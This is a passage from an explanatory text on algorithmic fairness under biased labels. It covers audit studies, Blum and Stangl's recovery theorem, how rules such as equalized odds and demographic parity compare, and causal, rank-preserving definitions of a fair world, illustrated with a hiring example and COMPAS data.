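An *audit study* tests the people who make the judgements. The firm could show managers identical accounts of good work, some under names common in group A and others under names common in group B. If managers rated the work "good" every time under group A names and 60% of the time under group B names, World 2 would be much more plausible. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name. An audit also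 tests today's managers, who may not be the ones who wrote the files.

An independent measure of the outcome can reveal label bias more directly. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the bias in the cost label only because they also had diagnoses and test results. Researchers can also compare candidate labels when several exist. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* does this for the same three healthcare labels with a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, and reports that small samples are enough to find the least biased label. The comparison helps only if at least one candidate is reasonably fair.

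The firm could also ask outside experts to re-rate a sample of past work without telling them who did it. If the experts found 50 good performers in group B, and managers had marked down 20 of them, the estimate of $v$ would be 40% with a standard error of about 7 points. That is imprecise but would be enough to reject World 1, if the experts don't share the managers' bias.

With an estimate of $v$, the firm can correct for the bias during training. In the method of Adriaensen and colleagues, a neural network predicts true performance, a fixed rule marks down the predictions at the known rate $v$, and training compares the result with the recorded ratings. With $v$ set to 0.4, the network should learn the World 2 figures of 75% and 25% for group B. If training also had to find $v$, the World 1 solution would fit exactly as well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the rate from domain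 knowledge, or from a small sample with both biased and correct labels, and do not cover unknown rates.

Even an upper limit on the error rate can help. If the firm knew that managers marked down at most 10% of group B's good performers, the true share would lie between 30% and 33%, which would rule out World 2.

The limit has to be tight, however, as Fogliato and colleagues show for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. COMPAS appeared calibrated by race when they compared its scores with rearrests. But if arrests had missed just 20 white reoffenders, all at one score level, and no Black reoffenders, COMPAS would fail the calibration test.

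If 12 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the two groups would have the same true rate of reoffending. Even so, the differences in error rates would grow for most ways of distributing the missed reoffenders. In the arrest data, COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender about 69% of the time. With 12 in 100 missed, the true figure could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

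The same analysis can make an apparently biased tool look fair. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a model seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it could already be calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided rearrest.

### How much damage wrong labels do

Researchers can measure the effect of label bias by adding it to a dataset. Ceccon and colleagues did this with the same datasets they had used in their experiments on removing groups. They changed positive labels to negative for part of the disadvantaged group in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. The table again gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, now for different shares of changed labels.

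| Dataset and disadvantaged group | None | 20% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 |
| Compas, African-Americans | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| German, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| NIH, women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
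| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |

In the Adult dataset, changing 20% of women's positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman. It caused a statistically significant increase in four of the eight rows, while removing all women did so in only two. This supports the conclusion that label bias is the greater danger, at least for ordinary training on datasets like these.

The damage was greatest where *subgroup separability* was high, that is, where a model could easily predict group membership from the inputs. In Adult, Crime and the NIH chest X-rays, the other features revealed the group almost perfectly, so models could learn to give lower predictions to the disadvantaged group alone. In Compas and Folktables they revealed much less, and the wrong labels also reduced true positive rates in the advantaged group. This kept the gap between the groups small, but the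 predictions were still not good.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With 20% of labels changed, leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight rows, but most of the reductions were smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for this advice is weak. The clearest case was unmarried people in Adult, where the gap fell by 13 points.

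The experiments also treat each dataset's original labels as correct. The Compas labels come from the criminal justice records that Fogliato and colleagues question, so the "none" column for Compas may already include considerable label bias.

### When the test labels are wrong too

Ceccon and colleagues could detect the damage because they kept a test set with unchanged labels. A firm or hospital usually tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a study of bias in medical imaging, warns that the results are then hard to interpret because there are no reliable correct answers to compare against.

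*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a test can be. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels of an image belong to an object. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines already drawn and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, leaving the men's unchanged. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together.

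With half of the women's outlines shrunk, accuracy measured against the altered outlines was 11.4 points lower for women than for men. With three quarters shrunk, that gap fell to 10.0 points, but the gap measured against the original outlines rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The model had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, so it agreed more often with the altered ones. A developer who compared the two models using the available labels would have chosen the much less fair one.

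The measured gap can also be larger than the true gap. When half of the women's outlines were enlarged instead, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7.

Removing group information from the representation did not solve the problem. With half of the outlines shrunk, the true gap was 5.5 points after ordinary training, 6.7 after adversarial training and 6.3 with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty. On a set of skin images, adversarial training and the penalty reduced the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, but they also slightly reduced overall accuracy.

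The researchers' method keeps the group information. It learns a separate drawing style for each group, then draws every outline in the style of a group chosen as reliable. The method cut the gap on faces to 0.5 points. It works only if somebody correctly identifies the group with the better labels. If the labels are biased in every group, it can reproduce the bias.

### Searching for wrong labels

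Several methods test the training data itself for label bias. Ceccon and colleagues train a model and measure how much worse it separates positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group. In nearly every dataset, this gap grew as they changed more labels. But the gap would be the same in World 1 and World 2, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

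Parikh and colleagues estimate label errors by finding pixels where the confident prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data differs from the label. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. When they shrank every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the model had learned the altered style. In the skin images, the estimated rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before they altered anything. That difference could come from worse labels or from images that are harder to outline.

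Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, try to trace a model's mistakes back to the training records behind them. An *influence function* estimates how the error on test case $k$ would change if training record $j$ counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence of } j \text{ on } k \approx -\,\nabla L_k^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j$$

Here $\nabla L_j$ and $\nabla L_k$ describe how the model's error on each case responds to small changes in its parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the parameters move when one record gains weight. A positive score means the training record increases the error on the test case. Jørgensen and colleagues average each record's scores over the test cases that the model gets wrong, and treat records with high averages as suspect.

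They tested the method on handwritten 4s and 9s, after relabelling 20% of the 9s in the training data as 4s. At one threshold, it flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. It did much worse on chest X-rays, where they had changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels also had high scores. In one example, only three of the ten most harmful records had wrong labels. One possible cause is that they used only the last layer of the X-ray model, because $H$ is too large to compute for all 11 million parameters.

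The method needs test cases with correct labels. Jørgensen and colleagues had these because they changed only the training labels. The method also works best when the input nearly determines the right answer. An image that looks like a 9 almost always is one, so a label of 4 stands out.

Job performance is less predictable. In the firm's files, 55 of the 100 certificate holders in group B have poor ratings. If the test ratings come from the same managers, the scores for these 55 people are the same in World 1 and World 2. Correct test ratings could show that the model underestimates group B, but not which people the managers had marked down. In World 2 the managers marked down 30 of the 55, but all 55 have identical records and so receive the same score.

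## When a fairness rule can undo a known bias in the data

The firm's files can't show whether managers underrated group B, but the firm may have other reasons to think they did, without knowing how often. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that in such a case, adding a fairness rule to training can produce the same classifier as plentiful unbiased data would, without anyone having to estimate the size of the bias. The rule makes the model less accurate on the files but more accurate about the people they describe.

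### Blum and Stangl's model

The model starts with an unbiased population in which group B makes up a share $r$. The most accurate classifier that the features allow is $h^*$. It may treat the groups differently, for instance by using experience in group A and certificates in group B, but it accepts the same share $p$ of each. It still makes mistakes, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Each person's true label differs from the prediction of $h^*$ with the same probability $\eta$, called the noise. Both groups therefore have the same prevalence, $p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta$.

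Bias then damages group B's data in up to two ways and leaves group A's data intact:

- Some people go missing. People in B with positive labels stay in the data with probability $\beta_+$, and those with negative labels with probability $\beta_-$.
- Some labels change. Each positive label that remains in B becomes negative with probability $v$.

Among people in B with the same true label, who goes missing or gets a wrong label is random and does not depend on their qualifications. World 2 of the running example fits this description, with nobody missing and $v$ at 0.4.

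### A worked case

In an invented example, 20% of 3,000 people are in group B. Half of each group is "above the line", meaning that $h^*$ accepts them. The noise is 0.3, and only one third of group B's positives remain in the data.

| | Positive in the population | Negative in the population | Positive in the data | Negative in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, above the line | 840 | 360 | 840 | 360 |
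| Group A, below the line | 360 | 840 | 360 | 840 |
| Group B, above the line | 210 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Group B, below the line | 90 | 210 | 30 | 210 |

In the population, most people above the line are positive, but in group B's data the negatives there outnumber the positives by 90 to 70. On these data $h^*$ makes 120 errors in group B, or 0.040 of the original population, while rejecting everyone in B makes only 100, or 0.033. Ordinary training therefore rejects the whole group, however much data of this kind it has, and this raises the true number of errors in B from 180 to 300.

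The equal opportunity rule adds the requirement that both groups have the same true positive rate in the data. The classifier $h^*$ satisfies it, because it accepts 840 of 1,200 recorded positives in A and 70 of 100 in B, or 70% of each. The missing positives came proportionally from above and below the line, so their absence doesn't change the rate. A classifier that rejects everyone in B but still accepts positives in A violates the rule.

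| Classifier | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject B, use $h^*$ for A | 720 | 100 | 820 | No |
| $h^*$ for both groups | 720 | 120 | 840 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 | Yes |

A classifier could also meet the rule by accepting different people in B, but that would add errors, because there are about 1.3 recorded negatives for each recorded positive above the line and seven below it. Rejecting the same fraction of the people above the line in both groups gives a total of between 840 and 1,300 recorded errors. So $h^*$ has the fewest recorded errors of any classifier that meets the rule.

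### The theorem and its conditions

Blum and Stangl prove that, with enough data, training under the equal opportunity rule recovers $h^*$ whenever two inequalities hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2v)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2v)\big]>0$$

The first inequality means that $h^*$ makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. The term $(1-r)(1-2\eta)$ comes from group A's intact data, so recovery is easier when A is large and the noise is low. In the worked example, the left-hand sides are about 0.31 and 0.44.

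Both inequalities hold for any amount of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below one third, or if B is at most a third and the noise is below a quarter. This assumes that some of B's people remain in the data and some of its positives keep their labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) later showed that the rule does not recover $h^*$ if either inequality fails.

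Undoing the bias can take a lot of data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated a population with 20% of people in group B and a noise of 0.4, then removed some of B's positives. They trained a seven-parameter model under an equalized odds rule, which in theory also works for this kind of bias. Averaged over different amounts of bias, the model matched $h^*$ on 84% of test people after training on 300 records, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. With 3,000 records, ordinary training came closer to $h^*$ than training with the rule when at most 20% of B's positives were missing. A firm with a few thousand files and a mild bias might therefore do better without the rule.

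### How other rules fare

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. This does no harm when only positive examples are missing from the data. In the worked case, $h^*$ accepts 30% of the recorded negatives in each group, so it meets the requirement. But when some true positives are wrongly labeled negative, the rule can exclude the best classifier.

Suppose that in World 2 a classifier accepts 80% of good performers and 20% of other employees in both groups. For 100 people in group B, the numbers are:

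| | People | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good performers rated "good" | 30 | 24 |
| Good performers marked down | 20 | 16 |
| Other employees | 50 | 10 |

The recorded true positive rate in group B is 24 of 30, or 80%, the same as in group A. But the classifier also accepts 26 of the 70 people in B with poor ratings, so the recorded false positive rate is 37% in B and 20% in A, although the true rates are equal. Making fewer real mistakes in B can't close this gap, because a 20% rate allows the classifier to accept only 14 people with poor ratings, and it already accepts 16 good performers whom managers marked down. To satisfy the rule, it would have to reject more good performers in B or make more mistakes in A.

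In Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, a model trained under equalized odds was also further from $h^*$ in group B when the groups' rates of wrong labels differed more, even with 30,000 records.

The same problem affects encoders trained for class-conditional invariance. In the running example, 75% of people with good ratings hold the certificate in both groups, but among people with poor ratings, 25% hold it in A and 39% in B. An encoder that must match the groups among people with poor ratings therefore has to lose some information about who holds the certificate, although the best encoder for World 2 keeps it. An encoder that only has to match the groups among people with good ratings can keep that information.

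Demographic parity has a different weakness. It rules out $h^*$ when two thirds of group B's positives are missing, because $h^*$ then accepts 50% of the recorded people in A but only 160 of 400, or 40%, in B. Wrong labels don't cause this problem, since changing labels doesn't change who is in the data and $h^*$ still accepts the same share of each group. Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity is inadequate for wrong labels too is therefore too strong. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which a demographic parity rule recovers $h^*$. When labels are wrong but nobody is missing, these conditions match those for equal opportunity.

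Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting group B's recorded positives until they make up the same share as in group A. In the worked case, counting each positive three times restores the original proportions, which importance weighting by group could not do. The method works for missing positives or for wrong labels, but it can fail when a group has both kinds of bias. Suppose B has 200 positives and 600 negatives, with no noise. If 400 negatives go missing and 100 positives are relabeled as negative, 100 of the remaining 400 people have positive labels. The share is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people above the line now have 100 positive and 100 negative labels, so $h^*$ has the same training error on B as rejecting everyone. The equal opportunity rule still recovers $h^*$.

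### Other populations and families of classifiers

In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone above the line has the same chance of a positive label, and so does everyone below it. Sharma and Deshpande relax this assumption. They start from the effect of the bias on each person in group B. If the true chance of a positive label is $q$, the chance in the biased data is

$$\tilde q=\frac{(1-v)\,q}{(1-c)\,q+c},\qquad c=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+}$$

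In the worked case $c$ is 3, so a true chance of 70% becomes 44% and a true chance of 30% becomes 12.5%. The bias keeps people within group B in the right order but moves those with a true chance of 70% below the usual cutoff of 50%. The equal opportunity rule corrects this by lowering B's cutoff. Any cutoff between 12.5% and 44% restores $h^*$.

The proof requires that gap between the two values, but Sharma and Deshpande show that the noise can vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half, provided that the groups have equal prevalence and $h^*$ satisfies equal opportunity. The conditions are the same as before, with the limit in place of $\eta$.

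Many real populations have no gap, because some people have chances close to 50%. For these populations, the researchers let the classifier abstain for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.3 of an error, the best classifier abstains on everyone whose chance is between 30% and 70%. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, and the inequalities hold with 0.3 in place of the noise, training on the biased data gives those people the same decisions. The theorem gives no guarantee for people on whom the classifier abstains, and a lower penalty increases their number.

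A further result covers restricted families of classifiers, such as linear models. Here the best classifier in the family must be fair and robust, meaning that it stays the best after any small change in the label probabilities, up to a size $\epsilon$. Sharma and Deshpande also require

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\beta_-\le\beta_+\le(1+\epsilon)\,\beta_-$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, as in the paper's illustration, a dataset that retains half of B's negatives must retain between 47.5% and 52.5% of B's positives. The theorem therefore allows a large part of group B to be missing only if positives and negatives go missing at almost the same rate. It would cover the worked case only if $\epsilon$ were at least two thirds.

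### Fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels

The theorem predicts that a fairness rule can appear to reduce accuracy when measured against biased labels while improving it against correct ones. In *Unlocking Fairness*, also from 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this prediction for demographic parity. They created artificial records with correct labels and equal prevalence across groups, then corrupted the labels to the disadvantage of one group. They also used the COMPAS reoffending data, treating the recorded outcomes as correct before corrupting them. For the main tests, they used a COMPAS subset in which the groups had equal recorded reoffending rates.

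One study corrupted some labels and compared ordinary training with three fairness methods. Against the corrupted labels, the fairer models sometimes scored worse than ordinary training, as earlier studies had found. Against the original labels, they scored better, and their advantage grew with the share of corrupted labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, a 2021 critique, argues that a trade-off measured on biased labels is actually between fairness and past unfairness.

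The result depended on equal prevalence in the two groups. When Wick and colleagues kept the difference in prevalence in COMPAS, fairness at first reduced accuracy, even on the original labels, and improved it only after they had corrupted enough labels.

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues corrupted 20% of labels and also made positives in the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. Two of the methods, which enforced equal rates on the training data, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. This can happen in the worked case, where $h^*$ accepts 40% of the recorded people in B, so a model that accepts 50% must take another 40 people from below the line. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model that correctly undoes this kind of bias can still show a demographic parity gap on the biased data. Wick and colleagues'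 third method avoided the problem by enforcing equal rates on unlabelled records from the intact population, which a firm may not have.

The meta-review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, praised its ideas but found its experiments lacking. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) later provided evidence from real data, using records of 856 students that included both their actual school results and other people's guesses of those results. Models were trained on the guesses and tested on both sets of labels. Making the models fairer reduced their accuracy on the guesses but increased it on the actual results. Methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer with only biased labels could choose the wrong method. However, this is one small dataset, and the actual results may also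 reflect some bias.

### What the theorem assumes

In the running example, training on the firm's files under the equal opportunity rule produces a classifier that selects certificate holders in both groups. Its recorded true positive rate is 75% in each group (75 of 100 in A and 45 of 60 in B). In World 2 this is the best classifier, with half as many errors in group B as the classifier from ordinary training. In World 1 it makes more errors than the ordinary one. The theorem assumes that the groups have equal prevalence, which is true only in World 2, so the firm has to know which world it is in before it can rely on the theorem.

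In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call Blum and Stangl's unbiased distribution "ideal by construction" because its best classifier is already perfectly fair. If the groups have different proportions of positives, training under a fairness rule can give very poor results. In one of Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B. After they removed 40% of B's positives, the model trained under equalized odds agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of people in B, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

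The form of the bias also matters. Suppose managers in World 2 had still marked down 40 good performers, but all 40 held certificates. Group B would still have 60 good ratings among 200 people. The recorded true positive rate for selecting certificate holders would then be 35 of 60, or 58%, compared with 75% in A, so the equal opportunity rule would exclude the best classifier. Sharma and Deshpande call the bias models they study too simplistic to represent real historical bias.

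Data can sometimes refute these premises. Favier and colleagues give an example in which every man with a PhD has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. If wrong labels occur at random among men with the same true label, this pattern means that the men's labels are either all correct or all reversed. The men's positive rate is 71%, while the women's labels are compatible with a true rate of at most 41%, so wrong labels of this kind can't have hidden equal prevalence. The same test rules out much less for the firm, whose files fit any common prevalence from 33% to 67%. Favier and colleagues add that when the data do fit the premises, many different biases could have produced the data.

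### Is such a premise reasonable?

Defenders can reply that ordinary training also relies on an assumption, even if it doesn't assume equal prevalence. A firm that accepts the classifier with the fewest errors on its files is assuming that the ratings are correct, as in World 1.

Wick and colleagues also answer the charge that their argument is circular. Assuming that the true labels are fair doesn't guarantee that a fairness rule improves accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. They still had to show the improvement by experiment. They argue that equal prevalence across groups is a natural assumption for qualities such as competence, which they see no reason to link to race or gender. But they say that anyone who finds the assumption unreasonable in a particular case should reject their conclusions there.

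Sometimes there is direct evidence for the premise. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The surveys of drug use and drug selling cited earlier support the premise for drug offences, but not for loan repayment or job performance.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) justifies equal prevalence differently, as a feature of a fair world, on the assumption that the observed differences result entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. This doesn't require groups to have equal rates today. But if discrimination has changed people's outcomes, a model that is accurate in the fair world may predict today's outcomes less accurately.

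The firm could test both of Blum and Stangl's premises by having outside experts re-rate past work from both groups. The new ratings could show whether good performers are equally common in the two groups and whether managers marked down certificate holders more often than others. The equal opportunity rule doesn't need an estimate of $v$, so a sample too small to measure $v$ precisely might still give the firm some reason to use the rule.

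## Defining the fair world that unbiased data would describe

Somebody has to define the fair world before anyone can judge how far the files depart from it. Outside experts could tell the firm how well people in group B performed, but not how well they would have performed with the training that group A received. The firm needs the second figure only if everybody in its fair world received that training.

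### Qualities and their measurements

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker cares about from the records that stand in for them. A college might look for grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only a survey in which applicants describe themselves. An employer might look for knowledge of the job but record years of experience. The qualities make up what the researchers call the *construct space*, and the records make up the *observed space*. Nobody sees the construct space, so any claim about it rests on an assumption. They describe two:

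- "What you see is what you get": the records accurately reflect the qualities.
- "We're all equal": the qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, whatever the records show.

In the running example, the first assumption holds in World 1 and the second in World 2.

The assumption that "we're all equal" can be a factual belief that the groups don't differ, or a decision to treat them as equal because any difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same either way, but evidence about how the groups perform today could refute only the factual belief.

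The quality also needs a definition. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college could judge applicants' abilities when they apply, their potential at birth, or the abilities they would have had with equal class backgrounds. The firm has a similar choice. If its refusal to train group B caused the 30% in World 1, the firm can accept that figure as group B's performance today and still hold that the groups would perform equally with equal training.

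Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people with similar qualities receive similar decisions. When the records are accurate, a procedure can achieve this by treating people with similar records similarly, except in yes-or-no decisions, where a cutoff always separates some people who are nearly identical. When the groups do not differ in their underlying qualities, a procedure avoids discrimination by giving every group the same distribution of decisions.

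Each approach fails under the other assumption. If the groups really differ, equalising decisions across them makes some people lose out to less qualified members of the other group. If the records are biased, treating people with similar records alike passes the bias on to the decisions.

### Which fairness rule suits which assumption

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the two assumptions to the usual fairness rules. In their terms, a model *amplifies disparity* if the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions is larger than the gap in the quality itself. An assumption supports a fairness rule if it implies both that no model satisfying the rule amplifies disparity and that a perfect model satisfies the rule.

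By this standard, "we're all equal" supports demographic parity. If the groups really differ, however, demographic parity limits accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the average of the model's accuracy in the two groups is then at most

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{true gap between the groups})$$

In World 1 the true gap is 20 points, so the limit is 90%. A model could be right about everyone in group A, but it would have to be wrong about 20 of every 100 people in group B to predict "good" for half of them.

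Equalized odds is a justified criterion when the records are accurate, but it doesn't prevent a model from amplifying bias in the records. In World 2, a model that copies the firm's ratings satisfies equalized odds when measured against the firm's files, but it produces a 20-point gap between groups that perform equally well.

Requiring predictions to be equally reliable in both groups, which is close to requiring calibration by group, doesn't prevent amplification under either assumption. On the firm's files, a model could meet this requirement while predicting "good" for almost everyone in A and almost nobody in B, because about half of the "good" predictions in each group would be right.

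Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true in practice. They introduce a number $\alpha$, the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real gap in the quality. The corresponding rule limits a model's gap to $\alpha$ times the recorded one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the firm's model may have a gap of up to 10 points, and demographic parity would limit average accuracy to 95%. But the firm can't estimate $\alpha$ from its files, because the same files fit both World 1, where $\alpha$ is 1, and World 2, where it is 0.

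A model can also be unfair without amplifying disparity. If half of each group performs well, a model that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions.

### A fair world defined by causes

To work out what any one person's record would look like in the fair world, the firm needs to know more than that the groups would be equal there. *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) offers a definition that makes this possible. In its "fictitious, normatively desired" world, the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. In the case of reoffending, this rules out any effect ethnicity might have on rearrest, whether directly through racial profiling or indirectly through education and place of residence.

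They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. Since no two people are alike in every respect, a society has to decide which differences count. The researchers want people outside machine learning to answer three questions:

- Which attributes are protected?
- Which quality should the decision depend on?
- How should a person's treatment vary with that quality?

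When ethnicity is the protected attribute, two defendants count as equals if they would have the same risk of reoffending without the effects of ethnicity, even if their risks differ today. People keep their own group in this fair world, whereas counterfactual fairness asks what a person's data would be if they belonged to a different group.

Some causal paths may seem acceptable. Suppose people in group B attend fewer of the firm's optional evening courses, and this lowers their scores on a work test. The firm might want to keep that effect and remove the others. Leininger and colleagues mention a variant of the definition that permits such paths.

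*What Is Fairness?* argues for removing every path, on the ground that many anti-discrimination laws require it. This argument isn't decisive everywhere because, as Yeom and Tschantz note, the doctrine of disparate impact makes exceptions for gaps with a sufficient justification, such as business necessity.

### Moving people to the same rank

*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) shows how to approximate the fair world from real records. The method assumes that people would keep the same rank within their group in that world. If a woman asks for a larger loan than 80% of women her age, the method replaces her amount with one larger than 80% of men her age ask for.

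Their example predicts credit risk, with sex as the sensitive attribute and men as the reference group:

1. Draw the causal graph. Sex and age both affect the loan amount, savings and credit risk, and the amount and savings also affect the risk. The fair world keeps all these arrows except the ones that start from sex.
2. Fit a separate model for each group. One model predicts the loan amount from age for women, and another does so for men.
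3. Find each woman's rank. Subtract the women's model's prediction from her actual amount, and rank the result among the same differences for all women.
4. Move her to the same rank among men. Find the difference at that rank among the men, and add it to the men's model's prediction for her age.
5. Do the same for savings and then for credit risk, using her new amount and savings to predict the risk.
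6. Train an ordinary model on the transformed records, without sex as a feature.
7. Transform each new applicant's features in the same way before making a prediction.

Leininger and colleagues describe such a transformation as a kind of fair representation learning. It works as an encoder, but its user states openly which effects it should remove. The lender must know each new applicant's sex to apply the transformation, although the final model doesn't use sex.

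The assumption about ranks may be wrong for individuals. If discrimination hurt some women more than others, their order would be different in the fair world. Bothmann and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the effect on a particular person, so they call the method "quasi-individual".

The changes can be large. *What Is Fairness?* applies the method to the COMPAS reoffending data as an illustration, with a simplified graph and White defendants as the reference group. The predicted risk for non-White defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, although it rose for 24% of them. For one 63-year-old non-White man, the method lowered the number of previous offences from 23 to 15 and the predicted risk from 83% to 30%.

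Another reason for that fall is that the model trained on transformed records gave each previous offence much less weight. Predictions therefore also fell for White defendants with long records, even though their own data had not changed. The prediction for one White man with 33 previous offences fell from 97% to 60%.

### Choices that the data cannot settle

Suppose scores on the firm's work test average 70 in group A and 60 in group B, with the same spread in both. Someone in B who scores 65 is 5 points above the group's average and ranks the same within B as someone who scores 75 does within A. If both groups' averages move to the midpoint, 65, both people's scores become 70.

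The firm might also decide that 4 points of the 10-point gap between the groups are legitimate, perhaps because they come from attendance at the evening courses. With A as the reference, group B then moves up by only 6 points, so a score of 65 becomes 71. The table also includes someone in group A with a score of 72.

| Fair world | Person in B | Person in A |
|---|---|---|
| None (recorded scores) | 65 | 72 |
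| Group A is the reference | 75 | 72 |
| Both groups move to the midpoint | 70 | 67 |
| Group B is the reference | 65 | 62 |
| Group A is the reference, with 4 points legitimate | 71 | 72 |

If none of the gap is legitimate, the person in B leads by 3 points whichever reference the firm chooses. The reference still affects who passes if the firm has a fixed pass mark. If that mark is 68, both people pass when A is the reference, only the person in B passes at the midpoint, and neither passes when B is the reference. Treating 4 points of the gap as legitimate puts the person in A ahead.

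Bothmann and colleagues (2023) call the different references "equally valid" ways to remove the effect of sex. In their experiments, switching the reference mainly shifted everybody's predictions up or down.

More data would not help the firm choose a row, because every row starts from the same recorded scores and a larger sample would only make the averages of 70 and 60 more precise. Research could estimate how much of the gap comes from the evening courses, but it could not show whether the firm should penalize people for missing them, some of whom may have had children to look after.

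Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, discusses a similar choice in college admissions. If an admissions panel believes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, it could treat a 1500 from that group like a 1600 from the other. A panel that attributes the difference to personal choices would have no reason to adjust the scores. Binns argues that people who seem to disagree about fairness measures often disagree about such moral and factual assumptions.

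The factual assumptions can be hard to check too. *Causal Humility* (2026) uses three automated methods to infer causes from the same features of the Adult income data. Causal paths that matter for fairness appear under some methods and are absent or unresolved under others. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which also uses Bothmann and colleagues' fair world, describes the need for a causal graph as an obvious drawback of the methods best suited to approximating that world.

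### Tests on simulated and real data

Researchers can test the transformation in a simulation because they create both the real world and the fair one. Bothmann and colleagues simulated 1,000 credit datasets. Average predictions for men and women differed by 11.2 percentage points before the transformation and by 0.2 points after it. The researchers then let sex affect age as well, but left that effect out of the graph. With this incorrect graph, the transformation reduced the gap from 17.2 points to 3.6, leaving about a fifth of it.

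Leininger and colleagues simulated a similar credit example 25 times. They compared the method with *fairadapt*, which also preserves ranks but adjusts the data as if everyone belonged to one group. In their fair world the groups have equal prevalence, so a model can satisfy fairness measures that normally conflict at the same time. In the table, 1 means no difference between the groups. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

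| Simulated data | Demographic parity | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Equal reliability of positive predictions | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Fair world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| After *fairadapt* | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| After Bothmann and colleagues' method | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |

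Both methods came close to the fair world on every measure. They had the benefit of a correct graph, with only a few variables.

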